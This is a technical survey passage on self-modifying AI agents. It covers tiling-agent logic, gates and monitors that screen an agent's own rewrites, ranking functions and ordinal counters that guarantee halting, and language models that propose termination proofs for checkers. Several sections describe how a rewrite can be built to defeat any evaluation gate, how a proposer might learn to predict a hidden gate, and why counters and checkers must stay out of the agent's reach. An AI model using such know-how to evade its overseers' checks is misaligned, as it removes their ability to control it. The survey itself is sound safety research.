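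An agent that knows its successor's theory is consistent can trust that theory about safety properties. Suppose Fₙ₊₁ proves that no version ever deletes a file outside its own folder, but some version does so at step 5,000. If the agent and its surroundings are computable, the deletion can be proved in arithmetic by calculating the first 5,000 steps. Fₙ₊₁ would then be inconsistent, but Fₙ proves that Fₙ₊₁ is consistent. Fallenstein gives "do not destroy the world" as an example of a suitable goal, provided there is a formula for computing whether the world still exists at any given time, though nobody has such a formula for the real world.

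The same reasoning fails for the claim that an agent will finish. If Fₙ₊₁ proved that a program halts but the program ran forever, no finite calculation would contradict the proof. The theory that proves arithmetic inconsistent is wrong in this way, even though it is consistent. None of the theories Fₙ proves a false halting claim, but Fₙ can't prove this about Fₙ₊₁. An agent that uses Fₙ can therefore rely on its successor to keep a promise never to delete a file, but not an open-ended promise to send a report. In the button example, the agent can't conclude that waiting is safe merely because the next version would have a proof.

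In return, the agent's successors eventually stop losing strength, apart from consistency claims of this kind. Each Fₙ proves everything that Fₙ₊₁ does, so its proof-theoretic ordinal is at least as large. Since ordinals can't decrease forever, the sequence must eventually become constant. Fallenstein conjectures that every ordinal in it is ε₀, the ordinal of ordinary arithmetic, in which case even the first successors lose no strength by this measure.

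A different series could support some promises to finish. In the previous section's table, endless series exist for claims that a program halts on every input, but no program can list one for claims that something eventually becomes true and stays true. The proof of the Procrastination Theorem uses a claim of the second kind, that some version will find no proof however long it searches. If each version searches only for a limited time, the claim becomes simpler, and a theory that is right about halting is also right about whether the button gets pressed. Either the first version finds no proof in time and presses the button, or it finds one and a later version presses it.

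Such series are hard to use, however. Łełyk and Walsh report that, for a listable series of consistent theories, ordinary arithmetic can't prove the single statement that each theory proves the next one consistent. A designer can check handovers one at a time, but can't use arithmetic to approve the whole series in advance.

### One theory for every successor

Fallenstein's other solution, *parametric polymorphism*, lets all versions use the same theory. As Soares explains it, the theory is arithmetic with an added symbol κ, which stands for a natural number whose value is left almost entirely unspecified. An agent must prove that its actions are safe for the next κ steps. A new axiom states that if κ is greater than 0 and the theory proves something about κ, then the same thing is true of κ − 1.

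Suppose the new version will act only on proofs that it is safe for κ steps. If κ is greater than 0, the old version can conclude that the new one is safe for at least κ − 1 steps. The handover takes one step, so if that step is also safe, the old version has a guarantee of κ steps. If κ is 0, the guarantee covers no steps and holds trivially. The new version can justify its own successor in the same way, using the same theory.

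Induction shows that the theory is sound whatever number κ stands for. If κ is 0, the new axiom is trivially true. If all the axioms hold when κ is n, then everything the theory proves is true when κ is n, which is the new axiom for κ = n + 1. A proof that the agent is safe for κ steps therefore shows that it is safe for any number of steps, so someone outside the system can conclude that it is always safe.

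This method also avoids the paradox. A proof that some version presses the button within κ steps must be valid when κ is 0, so the agent can find one only if it presses the button immediately. But the agent still promises only safety. Soares presents the method as a technical victory over the obstacle, but doubts that the theory would suit a real agent. It isn't clear what κ would represent to the agent.

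### The attempt to reach the ordinals

In the forum post *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*, Squark (2014) tried to extend the method. Squark had already removed κ from the goal in an earlier post. In that version, the agent can ask a black box whether κ is greater than a given number, and the box always answers yes. If the agent has a proof that an action achieves its goal provided κ is greater than 10, it may take the action once the box confirms that κ is greater than 10.

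However, κ is still a natural number in the theory, and it falls by 1 with each successor. The theory therefore implies that the line of fully trusted successors is finite, even though no version ever reaches the end. Squark let κ stand for an ordinal instead, so that the agents could prove that the line is endless. If κ is at least ω, the first agent would know that the line never ends. At ω + 1, its successor would know this too, and at ω·2 all later agents would.

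Soares objected in the comments that every descending sequence of ordinals is finite, so starting from an ordinal could make the line of successors longer but not endless. Squark replied that nothing descends, because the box gives each new version adjusted answers.

Squark later retracted the ordinal version because of an error in the proof. The proof replaced κ by κ − 1 at each handover. This works for 7 and for ω + 1, but not for *limit ordinals* such as ω, which have no immediate predecessor, and the proof couldn't exclude them.

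Choosing a smaller ordinal at a limit wouldn't fix the plan, because an agent at ω would again have a fixed number of successors, as on the ladder of theories. Squark's retraction doesn't affect the earlier version with natural numbers, but Squark acknowledges that this version has a different weakness. Because κ no longer limits the goal, an agent whose goal is to press the button at some point can put it off forever.

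### Changing the goal

Squark doesn't consider the paradox a severe problem, because one can restrict agents' goals. Fallenstein and Soares propose *discounting*, which makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 at every step from the first press onwards, with weights of 1/2 for the first step, 1/4 for the second, 1/8 for the third, and so on.

| First press | Value if only pressing counts | Discounted value |
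|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Step 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Step 3 | 1 | 1/4 |
| Step 11 | 1 | 1/1,024 |
| Never | 0 | 0 |

Without discounting, the agent can put off pressing the button at any step without losing value, even though it gets nothing if it never presses it. If the discount weights halve at each step, the agent loses half of the remaining value each time it waits, so it has a reason to press the button now.

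Discounting also turns the comparison between two actions into the kind of claim that Fallenstein's theories can handle. Let aₜ be the reward at step t after a proposed action, let bₜ be the reward after the default action, and let γₜ be the weight of step t. All rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the weights have a finite sum. The proposed action is at least as good as the default exactly if, for every pair of steps T and U,

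(sum of γₜ·aₜ up to step T) + (all weights after T) ≥ (sum of γₜ·bₜ up to step U).

The left side treats every reward after T as if it were 1, so it never underestimates the proposed action. If the action is worse, the inequality will fail once T and U are large enough, and a finite calculation will show this. Fₙ can therefore prove that if Fₙ₊₁ proves an action good enough, then it is good enough, provided a program can compute the rewards and weights.

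The drawback is that the distant future hardly matters. With the weights in the table, everything after step 20 counts for less than a millionth of the total. Slower discounting only moves this point later. A designer who wants people to survive indefinitely may not accept that long but finite survival is almost as good.

Squark's own restriction excludes fewer goals. It allows any goal that is a safety property, meaning that every failure can be detected from a finite initial part of the history. Squark's example is an agent that must output m² + 1 at each step m until the first step where it outputs something else, and that output must be 0. Any failure is visible at that step, and the agent can always succeed by outputting 0. The restriction excludes the button goal because the agent only has to press the button at some time, so no finite history can show that it has failed.

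For goals that an agent can meet to different degrees, Squark requires the utility function to be *semicontinuous*. For the button, this means that if a history is worth less than some amount, a finite beginning of that history already rules out reaching that amount. The discounted button qualifies, but so does an undiscounted goal of never deleting a file, for which a deletion at step one billion is as bad as one at step one.

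Semicontinuity excludes an obligation to do something eventually with no deadline, but an agent can still aim to press the button by Friday. Soares mentions a stronger form of parametric polymorphism, by Fallenstein, in which the agent must eventually do something but may choose the deadline later. This resembles a rank of ω. Neither repair lets an agent put off choosing a deadline forever.

A promise to halt becomes a promise to halt by a deadline, which an external limit can already guarantee.

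### Trust without proof

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, instead consider agents that choose the action with the highest expected utility and don't need a proof that it is good. An agent trusts its later self if it wouldn't prefer to modify that later self when given the chance. Demski and colleagues credit Armstrong with the observation that Löb's theorem doesn't apply to probabilistic reasoning. They then prove three results about agents that use *updateless decision theory*, which recommends the action an agent would have committed to before learning what situation it was in.

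In the first result, the agent chooses its responses to all possible situations at once. Demski and colleagues assume that only outward behavior affects the outcome, so for every plan that involves self-modification, there is an equally good plan that produces the same behavior without it. The agent therefore has no reason to prefer modifying itself. This result has little to do with trust, because the agent makes all its decisions in one calculation and never has to rely on a later self.

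The second result lets the agent choose one response at a time, which can cause coordination problems. Suppose an agent chooses twice between a red and a green button, and forgets its first choice before making the second. It earns $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times, and nothing for a mixture. If it expects its other choice to be red, it will choose red, although green both times would pay more. Such an agent could gain by modifying itself, so Demski and colleagues have to assume that problems like this don't arise, and they admit that their result depends mostly on this assumption.

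The third result is the only one in which the agent reasons about its later decisions without predicting them. It knows that it will follow the same decision rule later, but not which actions the rule will select. It must still estimate the value of a later choice as accurately as if it knew the choice. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. Each self-modification may change only one response and can't force another self-modification.

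These theorems offer little support for endless successors so far. The first two assume that repeated self-modification always settles on a definite behavior, which rules out endless loops of rewrites, and the third excludes chains of rewrites altogether. All three show only that the agent doesn't strictly prefer to modify itself, so it might still do so when modifying itself is as good as not doing so. Demski and colleagues describe their results as preliminary sketches and expect that later work can relax the limits on self-modification. But they doubt that learning agents can do without them entirely, because an agent can't observe the full consequences of an infinite chain of self-modifications in any finite time.

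## What can be guaranteed when a procedure rewrites itself

Proof checkers, test suites and monitors can all screen an agent's proposed rewrites. Sceptics object that no automatic check can accept every good rewrite and reject every bad one. They rely on a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953 about properties of what a program does, such as "halts on every input" or "never outputs a password". If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no program can decide in every case which ones have it. The theorem doesn't cover properties of the code itself, such as being at most 100 lines long, which a program can easily check.

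### A rewrite that runs the gate

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of reasoning to agents that replace themselves. In its model, the agent is a program p, a proposed rewrite is a program q, and every program has a true score J. A gate receives p and q and always halts with a decision. The gate is sound if it accepts q only when J(q) > J(p), and complete if it accepts q whenever J(q) > J(p). The true score may be uncomputable, because an agent's quality can depend on everything it would ever do.

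Even a very simple score is enough to defeat every gate. Let J be 1 if a program halts on input 0 and outputs 1, and let J be 0 otherwise. Let p be a program that outputs 0, so that J(p) = 0. For any gate, there is a program q that does the following on input 0:

1. It runs the gate on the pair (p, q).
2. If the gate accepts, q outputs 0.
3. If the gate rejects, q outputs 1.

By Kleene's recursion theorem, there is a program q that runs the gate on its own text, then scores 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it. Because the gate always halts, q does too. If the gate accepts q, it has accepted a program that is no improvement, so it isn't sound. If the gate rejects q, it has rejected an improvement, so it isn't complete.

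The argument works for any score that depends only on behavior and gives two programs different, comparable values. For such a score, q imitates the worse or the better program instead of outputting 0 or 1. The argument also works when the proposer and the reviewer are separate agents, because a single program can simulate both.

Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this theorem nearly restates Rice's theorem. Once p is fixed, "scores higher than p" is a property of what q does, so Rice's theorem already rules out a perfect gate. Their proof also constructs, for each gate, an explicit candidate on which it fails, and they compare this candidate to an agent that exploits its evaluator. But one such candidate per gate doesn't show how often a gate would fail in practice. Moser and colleagues describe their results as worst-case limits that leave room for useful gates in restricted settings.

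### Search, randomness and secrecy

A developer might accept a method that finds one improvement without judging every candidate. Suppose a search program receives p and the code of a generator that produces proposals. The program must always halt, and it must return an improvement if the generator produces any. Rice's theorem does not cover this task, but Moser and colleagues prove that it is also impossible.

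The counterexample is a generator whose first proposal is a program q and whose other proposals are all p, the program to be improved. On input 0, q runs the search on this same generator and outputs 0 if the search returns q, and 1 otherwise. If the search returns q, then q is not an improvement. If it returns anything else, then q is the only improvement among the proposals, and the search has missed it. The search therefore fails on this generator even if it can read the generator's code.

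Randomness doesn't help either. Suppose a gate flips coins and is right with probability at least 2/3 on every pair of programs. If it halts for every sequence of flips, there are only finitely many sequences, so a deterministic program could try them all and return the more probable answer. That program would be a gate that is always right, which can't exist.

Keeping the gate secret makes it harder for an agent to construct a bad candidate, but the candidate still exists. A proposer can also learn to predict a hidden gate from its past decisions. Giving the gate a memory only changes which candidate defeats it, since the theorem applies separately to each state of the memory. The theorems don't cover a gate that asks a person for a decision, because it isn't a program, but they also don't show that people would decide any better.

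These results all concern gates that must be both sound and complete. Either property is easy to get alone, since a gate can be sound by rejecting everything or complete by accepting everything. A more useful gate, like the Gödel machine's, accepts a rewrite only with a proof that it is an improvement. This gate is sound if its proof system is sound, but it misses infinitely many improvements.

To see why, suppose the gate missed only finitely many. A program could list every pair (p, q) that the gate accepts by trying all candidates and proofs, and it could include the missing pairs as well. Now let q always output 1. The pair (p, q) would appear on the list exactly if J(p) = 0. One could then decide whether p outputs 1 on input 0 by running p alongside the listing program until p halted or (p, q) appeared. That would solve a version of the halting problem, so no such program exists.

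Someone who only wants an agent to halt can accept this loss, as the designers of proof assistants do.

### Bounded tests and a falling true score

Moser and colleagues also show how to restore both guarantees for a weaker score. A program's bounded score is 1 only if it outputs 1 within T steps. The gate considers a fixed number of proposals, gives the generator a limited time to produce each one, and simulates each for at most T steps. It returns the first whose bounded score is higher than p's. This search always halts. Any program it returns raises the bounded score, and it finds an improvement if one is among the proposals it receives in time. The limits can vary from case to case, as long as the gate can compute them before it starts.

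The self-referential candidate fails here because of its running time. To reverse the verdict, q would have to run the search, which would simulate q. So q would have to finish simulating its own run before finishing that run. It can't do this within T steps, so its bounded score is 0.

But the guarantee covers only the bounded score. Moser and colleagues construct a series of rewrites that raise this score while the agent gets worse. In the following case, an agent has six tasks. Its bounded score counts the tasks it completes correctly within the time limit, and its true score also counts correct answers that arrive late.

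| Version | Correct in time (bounded score) | Correct but late | Wrong | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| After update 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| After update 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| After update 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Each of the three updates makes one late answer fast and another late answer wrong. The gate accepts all three because it has no access to the late answers, so this can happen even when nobody is trying to deceive it.

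The rank of these rewrites is 6 minus the bounded score. It falls with every accepted update and can't go below 0, so the gate accepts at most six updates. A proof that the rewriting ends doesn't show that the final agent is better than the first.

Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer time limit, which would reveal the loss. But if this restores the original agent, the bounded score drops from 3 to 0 and the rank rises from 3 to 6. The same three updates can then happen again. To guarantee halting, a developer would have to limit the number of restorations or keep the longer time limit from then on.

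### An ordinal that counts rewrites and steps

Limiting the number of rewrites and the number of steps in each version guarantees that an agent halts, with no need to evaluate the rewrites themselves. Let r be the number of rewrites left and s the number of steps left in the current version, and let the procedure's rank be ω·r + s. An ordinary step lowers s by 1. A rewrite lowers r by 1 and may set s to any natural number. Both lower the rank, and every decreasing sequence of ordinals is finite, so the agent halts.

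| Event | Rewrites left | Steps left | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 1 | ω·2 + 1 |
| Rewrite that grants a million steps | 1 | 1,000,000 | ω + 1,000,000 |
| 999,999 ordinary steps | 1 | 1 | ω + 1 |
| Rewrite that grants 50 steps | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 50 ordinary steps | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first rewrite gives the agent a million steps, yet the rank falls, because ω + 1,000,000 is below ω·2.

The proof fails without r. If each version has one step and uses it to install another such version, every version halts but the procedure as a whole runs forever.

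Some versions may need more than a step count. For example, a version that begins by writing a task list of any length needs a rank of at least ω. The designer can then allow each version any rank below ω² and use ω²·r + s for the whole procedure. The designer has to fix a ceiling for the versions' ranks in advance.

The gate in this design doesn't have to decide whether a rewrite is an improvement, so the theorem of Moser and colleagues doesn't apply to it. Rice's theorem isn't an obstacle either, because the design doesn't require deciding whether an arbitrary program halts. A harmful rewrite can still pass the gate.

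### What has to stay fixed

The gate must check the new step bound before it hands over control. It can require a proof that the new version finishes within s steps, or have a monitor stop the new version after s steps. In either case, s must be a definite number by the handover. If the new version could compute s while running, that computation might never finish.

The agent must also be unable to rewrite the counter r, the rule for computing the rank, or the checker. Otherwise a rewrite could reset r from 0 to 2.

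Finally, the designer must fix the notation for ordinals, as on the ladder of theories. This is easy for ordinals of the form ω·r + s, because the checker only has to compare two pairs (r, s) of natural numbers, r first and then s.

The ranks ω·r + s all lie below ω², and larger ordinals need more care. Mathematicians also use ordinals to count how often a computation changes its answer. *Asymptotic density and the Ershov hierarchy* (2013) explains that, from ω² upwards, the problems one can solve with a given ordinal number of changes depend on the notation for that ordinal. *Nonlowness independent from frequent mind changes* (2019) therefore imposes extra conditions on the notation to make the count meaningful.

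*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, 2026) gives a protocol with a similar structure. An agent learns a hidden rule by asking a teacher questions, and it may rewrite the part of itself that chooses the questions. In Lu's example, the rule selects some of the last three binary digits of a number and outputs 1 if an odd number of the selected digits are 1.

Suppose the rule selects the last two digits. The teacher's answers for 3, 5 and 6 are then 0, 1 and 1. A rule that selects only the third digit from the right gives the same answers, so they don't settle which rule is correct. The answer for 6 is always the sum of the answers for 3 and 5 (with 1 + 1 counted as 0). Lu's protocol detects this and rejects 6 before the agent asks about it. Asking about 1 instead settles the rule for every number.

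The number of independent answers still missing starts at 3 and falls with every question. In each round, the protocol runs the agent's question-chooser for a limited number of steps. If the chooser produces nothing useful, the protocol takes a question from a fixed list. The rank of the example is ω·d + s, where d is the number of missing answers and s is the number of steps left in the round. A bad rewrite can waste steps but can't prevent the procedure from finishing.

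As in the design with r, the guarantee requires a part that the agent can't change, in this case the stored answers and the test for new information. Lu's protocol also assumes that the teacher is always right and that the agent knows the form of the rule in advance. Lu proves that no program can extract the necessary information about the form from arbitrary code, so someone has to supply it.

### Rewrites that must bring a minimum gain

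A statistical test can also limit the number of rewrites. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) studies agents that learn to classify examples and can change the family of rules they choose from. The paper measures a family's *capacity* by its VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the family can label in every possible way. For instance, an agent might classify points on a line by whether a polynomial is positive or negative at each point. A polynomial of higher degree can change sign more often, so polynomials of that degree can fit more patterns.

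An agent that raises the degree whenever this improves its fit, with no cap, can make a learnable task unlearnable. No fixed number of examples would then be enough to ensure that it finds a nearly optimal rule for every possible source of examples. Wang and colleagues prove that learnability survives self-modification if and only if the set of all rules the agent can reach has bounded capacity.

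Capping the capacity of each version does not cap the capacity of the whole series. A version that can use only one rule has a capacity of 0, but a long series of such versions could reach every possible rule. Similarly, bounding the steps in each version does not prove that the procedure halts unless the number of versions is also bounded.

Wang and colleagues propose a gate with two conditions. Every new version must stay within a family of capped capacity, which the designer fixes beforehand. It must also lower the error on a separate set of validation examples by at least 2ε + τ, where ε allows for sampling error and τ is the required gain. With high probability, each accepted rewrite then lowers the true error by at least τ, and the number of accepted rewrites is at most

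(initial error − lowest possible error in the capped family) / τ.

With an initial error of 30 percent, a lowest possible error of 10 percent and a τ of 2 percentage points, the gate accepts at most ten rewrites.

The fixed gain rules out an endless series of ever smaller improvements. If the gate keeps using the same validation examples, every accepted rewrite lowers the measured error by at least 2ε + τ, and that error can't drop below 0. This argument doesn't need probability, which matters only for the claim that the agent really improves. But a rejected proposal doesn't lower the error, so the agent could keep making proposals forever unless something limits those too.

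The statistical guarantees assume that all examples are independent draws from one unchanging source, which is doubtful for an agent whose actions affect what it sees next. Wang and colleagues also analyze only one kind of modification at a time, unless one defines the joint set of everything the agent can reach. They also require "gate integrity", which means that the gate must stay the same or any change to it must preserve the cap.

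It can be hard to tell whether the range of solutions an agent can reach is fixed. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) considers coding agents that rewrite their own tools while the model's weights stay frozen. An agent struggling with an unreliable test might write a script that isolates the fault, then use it in later rounds to check patches it couldn't check before. The paper argues that improvement levels off if the set of reachable patches stays fixed and quality has a maximum, but that it can continue if the set keeps growing. An agent's improvement therefore won't necessarily level off just because its model's weights are frozen.

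### Gates that accept a small risk

A gate that sorts rewrites by measured features will sometimes accept an unsafe one. If it runs forever, it has to become stricter over time to keep the total risk bounded. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) examines how this affects the number of safe rewrites the gate accepts.

Let δ be the chance that the gate accepts an unsafe rewrite. If safe and unsafe rewrites overlap in the features the gate measures, the chance of accepting a safe one is at most C·δ^β, where C and β are constants and β is less than 1. Suppose δ at step n is 1/n² and β is 3/4. The chance of accepting a safe rewrite at step n is then at most C/n^1.5. These chances have a finite sum, so the expected number of safe rewrites the gate accepts is finite, however long it runs. Scrivens proves that the expected number is finite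 whenever δ shrinks at least as fast as 1/n^p for some p greater than 1, provided the overlap meets a technical condition.

In one calculation, the gate considers a million proposed rewrites, and its chances of accepting an unsafe one may total at most 1. If the measurements for safe and unsafe rewrites follow bell curves one standard deviation apart, its chances of accepting a safe one total at most about 87. For a sound gate that accepts half of all safe rewrites, that second total would be 500,000.

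This is a limited argument for proofs over tests. The theorem doesn't cover some schedules on which δ shrinks more slowly while the total risk stays finite, although Scrivens derives a separate ceiling for any finite number of proposals. The calculation also counts every safe rewrite as useful, even those that improve nothing.

### Revisions that stop without anyone knowing

An agent may stop revising its answer without ever being able to tell that it has stopped. Lu calls this *limiting revision*. For each input, the procedure keeps producing guesses forever but changes its guess only finitely many times.

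The halting problem has a procedure of this kind. The procedure starts with the guess "runs forever" and runs the given program one step at a time. If the program halts, the procedure changes the guess to "halts". The guess changes at most once and is eventually right for every program. But as long as the guess is "runs forever", nobody can be sure that it won't change.

By the classical limit lemma, limiting revision can answer exactly those yes-or-no questions that a program could answer using a device that solves the halting problem. *Provably Δ⁰₂ and weakly descending chains* (2010) studies how fast a procedure's guesses settle when a formal theory can prove that they do. Lu shows that no program can always find a point after which the guess stays the same, even for procedures that change their guess at most once. Such a program could solve the halting problem by waiting until that point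 and reading the guess.

The number of changes left is a rank for the revisions. In the halting example, it starts at 1 and falls to 0 if the guess changes. This proves that there are finitely many revisions, but not that the procedure halts, because the number can stay at 1 while the steps continue forever. The rank ω·r + s includes s because r alone only proves that the agent makes finitely many rewrites, and its last version may still run forever.

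People often stop a procedure once its results have stayed the same for a while, as Shrivastava's rule does with drafts, but this may stop it too early. Lu tested such a stopping rule on a learner that had to identify hidden rules with 8, 12 or 16 binary features. The learner was supposed to stop querying the teacher only once its error was at most 2 percent. In one setting, where about nine in ten inputs came from a restricted set, it stopped with too large an error in 193 of 600 trials. A learner that used a supplied list of questions always identified the hidden rule exactly, with one question per feature. It had the form of the hidden rule in advance, so it could determine when it had finished.

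### Whether safety can survive endless change

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) concludes that an algorithm can certify a system's lasting safety only if the system's behavior has stopped changing.

Gumbau Mezquita's theorem concerns a rule that rewrites every program into another, and a property of behavior that defines which programs are safe. It states that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the rewrite preserves its status as safe or unsafe. The theorem assumes that the rule's effect depends only on what a program does, not on how its code is written. It also assumes that a program that never answers is unsafe and stays unsafe after the rewrite, and that the rule makes at least one safe program unsafe. Gumbau Mezquita describes the result as Rice's theorem "one level up", since whether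 a program keeps its safety status is also a property of its behavior.

The theorem is valid, but the conclusion about lasting safety doesn't follow from it. Let "safe" mean that a program halts on every input, and let the rewrite rule work like this:

- If the program's answer to input 0 is even, the new program adds 2 to all of the old program's answers.
- If the answer to input 0 is odd, or there is none, the new program runs forever on every input.

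This rule meets all the assumptions. For instance, it makes the program that always answers 1 unsafe. But if we start with the program that always answers 0, the next version always answers 2, the one after that always answers 4, and so on. The behavior changes with every rewrite, and a short induction proves that every version halts. For any program already known to be safe, we can predict the effect of the next rewrite by running the program on input 0. The theorem rules out a test that sorts all programs, including those that may never answer, but it still allows a proof about one particular series of versions.

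Gumbau Mezquita also considers checkers that test a finite set of inputs at each stage and accept a program if all the tested answers are right. For any such checker with a known schedule of tests, he constructs a series of programs that are right on the current test inputs and wrong on all others. The checker accepts every version, though none is safe. Accepting agents on their test scores, as Zhang and colleagues do, has the same weakness. But the construction assumes that the checker uses only a program's answers. A checker that is given the code and a ranking function can establish with a finite proof that the program halts on infinitely many inputs.

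Gumbau Mezquita argues that using one AI system to supervise another doesn't help, because the supervisor would need its own supervisor, and so on without end. His argument assumes that every supervisor can also rewrite itself in ways that might make it unsafe. A checker for the rank ω·r + s doesn't need to rewrite itself, and can be a short program that people verify once and then keep out of the agent's reach.

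## Whether a learned model can supply the ranking function

A checker can confirm that a ranking function decreases, but someone has to find the function first. Traditionally, people do this by hand or use provers that search through functions of a fixed form. They can also ask a language model whether the procedure halts and trust its answer, or ask it only for a ranking function and have a checker test that function.

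In the second design, a wrong guess wastes time but can't produce a false guarantee. If the procedure halts but the model proposes a bad ranking function, the checker rejects it and halting remains unproven. If the procedure can run forever, it has no ranking function, so a sound checker rejects everything the model proposes. As with Fallenstein and Soares's suggester, nobody has to trust the model, because the guarantee depends only on the checker being sound and checking the program that will actually run.

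A bare verdict comes with nothing to check. If a model wrongly claims that a program halts, no finite log can refute the claim.

### Networks trained on recorded runs

Researchers used this guess-and-check design before large language models became common. Giacobbe, Kroening and Parsert (2021), in *Neural Termination Analysis*, trained a small neural network for each program, and the network itself served as the ranking function. One of their examples is a loop that adds 1 to x as long as x is less than y or less than z. No linear formula is a rank for it. For instance, y + z − x falls at every step, but it has no lowest value because y and z can start anywhere. What works is

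max(y − x, 0) + max(z − x, 0).

This formula is never negative. While the loop runs, at least one of its two terms is positive and falls by 1, and neither ever rises. Each neuron they used outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise, so a network with two hidden neurons can compute the formula exactly.

Their tool, νTerm, works in three stages:

1. It runs the program on random inputs and records the variables at the start of each round.
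2. It trains the network so that its output falls by at least a fixed amount δ from each record to the next. The penalty for a pair of records is max(new output − old output + δ, 0), which is zero exactly when the output falls far enough.
3. It asks a solver whether the output falls by δ for all possible values of the variables, including those that never occurred in the recorded runs.

The network's design keeps its output from dropping below 0, so a yes from the solver completes the proof.

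Giacobbe and colleagues tested νTerm on 110 terminating programs from two existing collections and 14 they wrote themselves. The table shows how many programs each tool proved to terminate, with a limit of one minute per program. The figures for νTerm are averages over five runs.

| Tool | Aprove_09 (38 programs) | term-crafted (72 programs) | New set (14 programs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| νTerm | 34.6 | 49.6 | 13 |
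| AProVE | 34 | 64 | 3 |
| Ultimate | 34 | 61 | 1 |
| DynamiTe | 31 | 46 | 7 |

νTerm proved that 76.6 percent of the existing programs halt, and AProVE did so for 89.1 percent. νTerm did better than AProVE on the new set, but Giacobbe and colleagues had chosen its programs to highlight conditions that older tools handle badly, such as products of variables and conditions joined by "or". One of these loops starts a at 0 and raises it by 1 while 4a² is at most n. A single neuron can compute its rank, max(n − a + 1, 0), yet neither AProVE nor Ultimate proved that it halts. The results on the new set show that the older tools had gaps, but they don't measure how often such loops occur in ordinary software.

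Learning from recorded runs also has weaknesses. A loop that replaces x with −2x + 10 while x is positive runs for more than one round only if x starts at 1, 2, 3 or 4, so random inputs give the network little to learn from. The network can also learn a correct rank that the solver can't confirm. Suppose a loop counts i up to 100 and keeps a copy of i in j. In every recorded run i and j are equal, so the network may learn 100 − j. Unless the solver is given the fact that i and j are always equal, it must also consider states such as i = 5 and j = 200. From there, the network's output would rise from 0 to 94 in one step, so the solver rejects the rank.

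### Proposal, counterexample and retry

A language model can propose a ranking function from a program's code, without recorded runs. *Leveraging LLMs for Program Verification* (Kamath, Mohammed and colleagues, 2024) presents LOOPY, a toolchain in which a model proposes ranking functions and invariants for C programs, and an existing checker, Frama-C, tests them. If a proposal fails, LOOPY prompts the model again without including the reason for the failure.

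Medley and Manolios added that information. They connected two models with publicly available weights, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-32B, to the theorem prover ACL2s. One of their examples closely resembles the first section's loop with x and y, but y has the opposite sign. A function f(x, y) calls f(x + y, y − 1) as long as x is not negative. Its rank, (y + 1)² + 2x, falls with each call by

(y + 1)² + 2x − [y² + 2(x + y)] = 1.

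Suppose a model proposes x as the rank. ACL2s checks that the proposal is well-formed and tries to prove that the rank decreases with every call. If the proof fails, ACL2s searches for a counterexample, such as x = 0 and y = 1, where the call raises x to 1. The model receives the counterexample and tries again. If ACL2s finds no counterexample, the rank may be valid but hard to prove, and the model receives output showing where the proof got stuck. This continues until a proof succeeds or the attempt reaches its limit on time or on the length of the model's text.

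The researchers started from 42 functions from a university course and termination competitions. In one setting, gpt-oss-120b proved 70 percent of the course problems and 93 percent of the competition problems, compared with 65 and 63 percent for ACL2s alone. For the function that triples one number and doubles the other, which ACL2s had returned as a termination core, the model found the rank 3y/x, rounded down, in only two of twenty attempts.

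Since models might have memorized published solutions, Medley and Manolios also generated new functions by combining old ones. The simplest combination adds a switch that determines which of two functions runs. If one function counts a down and the other counts b down, a + b is a rank for the combination, because each step lowers one number and leaves the other unchanged. In general, the sum of the two functions' ranks is a rank for the combination.

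The model often failed to split a combination of two functions into its parts. Suppose it finds a rank for one function in 80 percent of attempts and for the other in 50 percent. If it always split the combination correctly, it should find a rank for the combination in about 40 percent of attempts. Medley and Manolios made this comparison for ten difficult combinations, with twenty attempts each. On seven of them, the model's success rate was no higher than predicted, and often lower. Explaining in the prompt how the functions had been combined made no major difference. Ten problems are a small sample, but the result suggests that a model can find both halves of a proof separately and still fail to combine them.

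Medley and Manolios therefore left the splitting to ACL2s. It gives each termination core to the model instead of a human user, and the model proposes a rank for that loop alone. If ACL2s confirms the rank, it tries the whole function again with that rank as a hint. On the functions with a switch, this solved 39 percent more problems than the best setup in which the model had to handle whole functions, and more than three times as many as ACL2s alone. ACL2s can easily separate the two halves of these functions, so the gain on ordinary code might be smaller.

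Both models did best when they were given only their latest error, and worse when they were also given all the earlier ones. For gpt-oss-120b, retrying with no feedback was among the four best settings. Some of the benefit of these loops therefore comes from guessing again, which is safe as long as the checker tests every guess.

### Ranks for C programs

Li and colleagues' system, RAINFALL, applies the same approach to C programs. It marks four places in a program for the model to fill in with code that declares variables for the rank, saves the old rank at the start of each loop iteration, computes the new one at the end, and asserts that the rank has fallen in the required way. Proving that the loop halts then becomes a matter of proving that no assertion ever fails, which is a safety property that UAutomizer can check.

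RAINFALL first checks that the model hasn't altered the original program and that the assertions are complete. A model might assert that x stays non-negative in the second phase of a loop, but not that x falls. UAutomizer could then verify the assertions without proving that the loop halts. In tests on 170 programs, incomplete answers were the most common error, accounting for 16 of 24 cases.

Li and colleagues demonstrate the method on the same loop with x and y, which runs while x is positive. One plausible wrong answer is the multiphase rank (−y, x − 2). UAutomizer refutes it with x = 1 and y = 1. Both entries are then −1, so the last phase should be over, but the loop runs again because x is still positive. Given this counterexample, the model corrects the rank by changing the second entry to x.

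With the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, RAINFALL proved 333 of 358 test programs, and LOOPY proved 314 with the same model. PROTON 2.1, which won the termination category in a 2026 verification competition, proved 311. RAINFALL and PROTON together proved 346, so each proved some programs that the other didn't. RAINFALL proved 302 programs on the model's first answer and 321 within one revision. In a separate test on 170 programs, it proved 161 with detailed feedback and 155 with feedback limited to whether the answer was correct.

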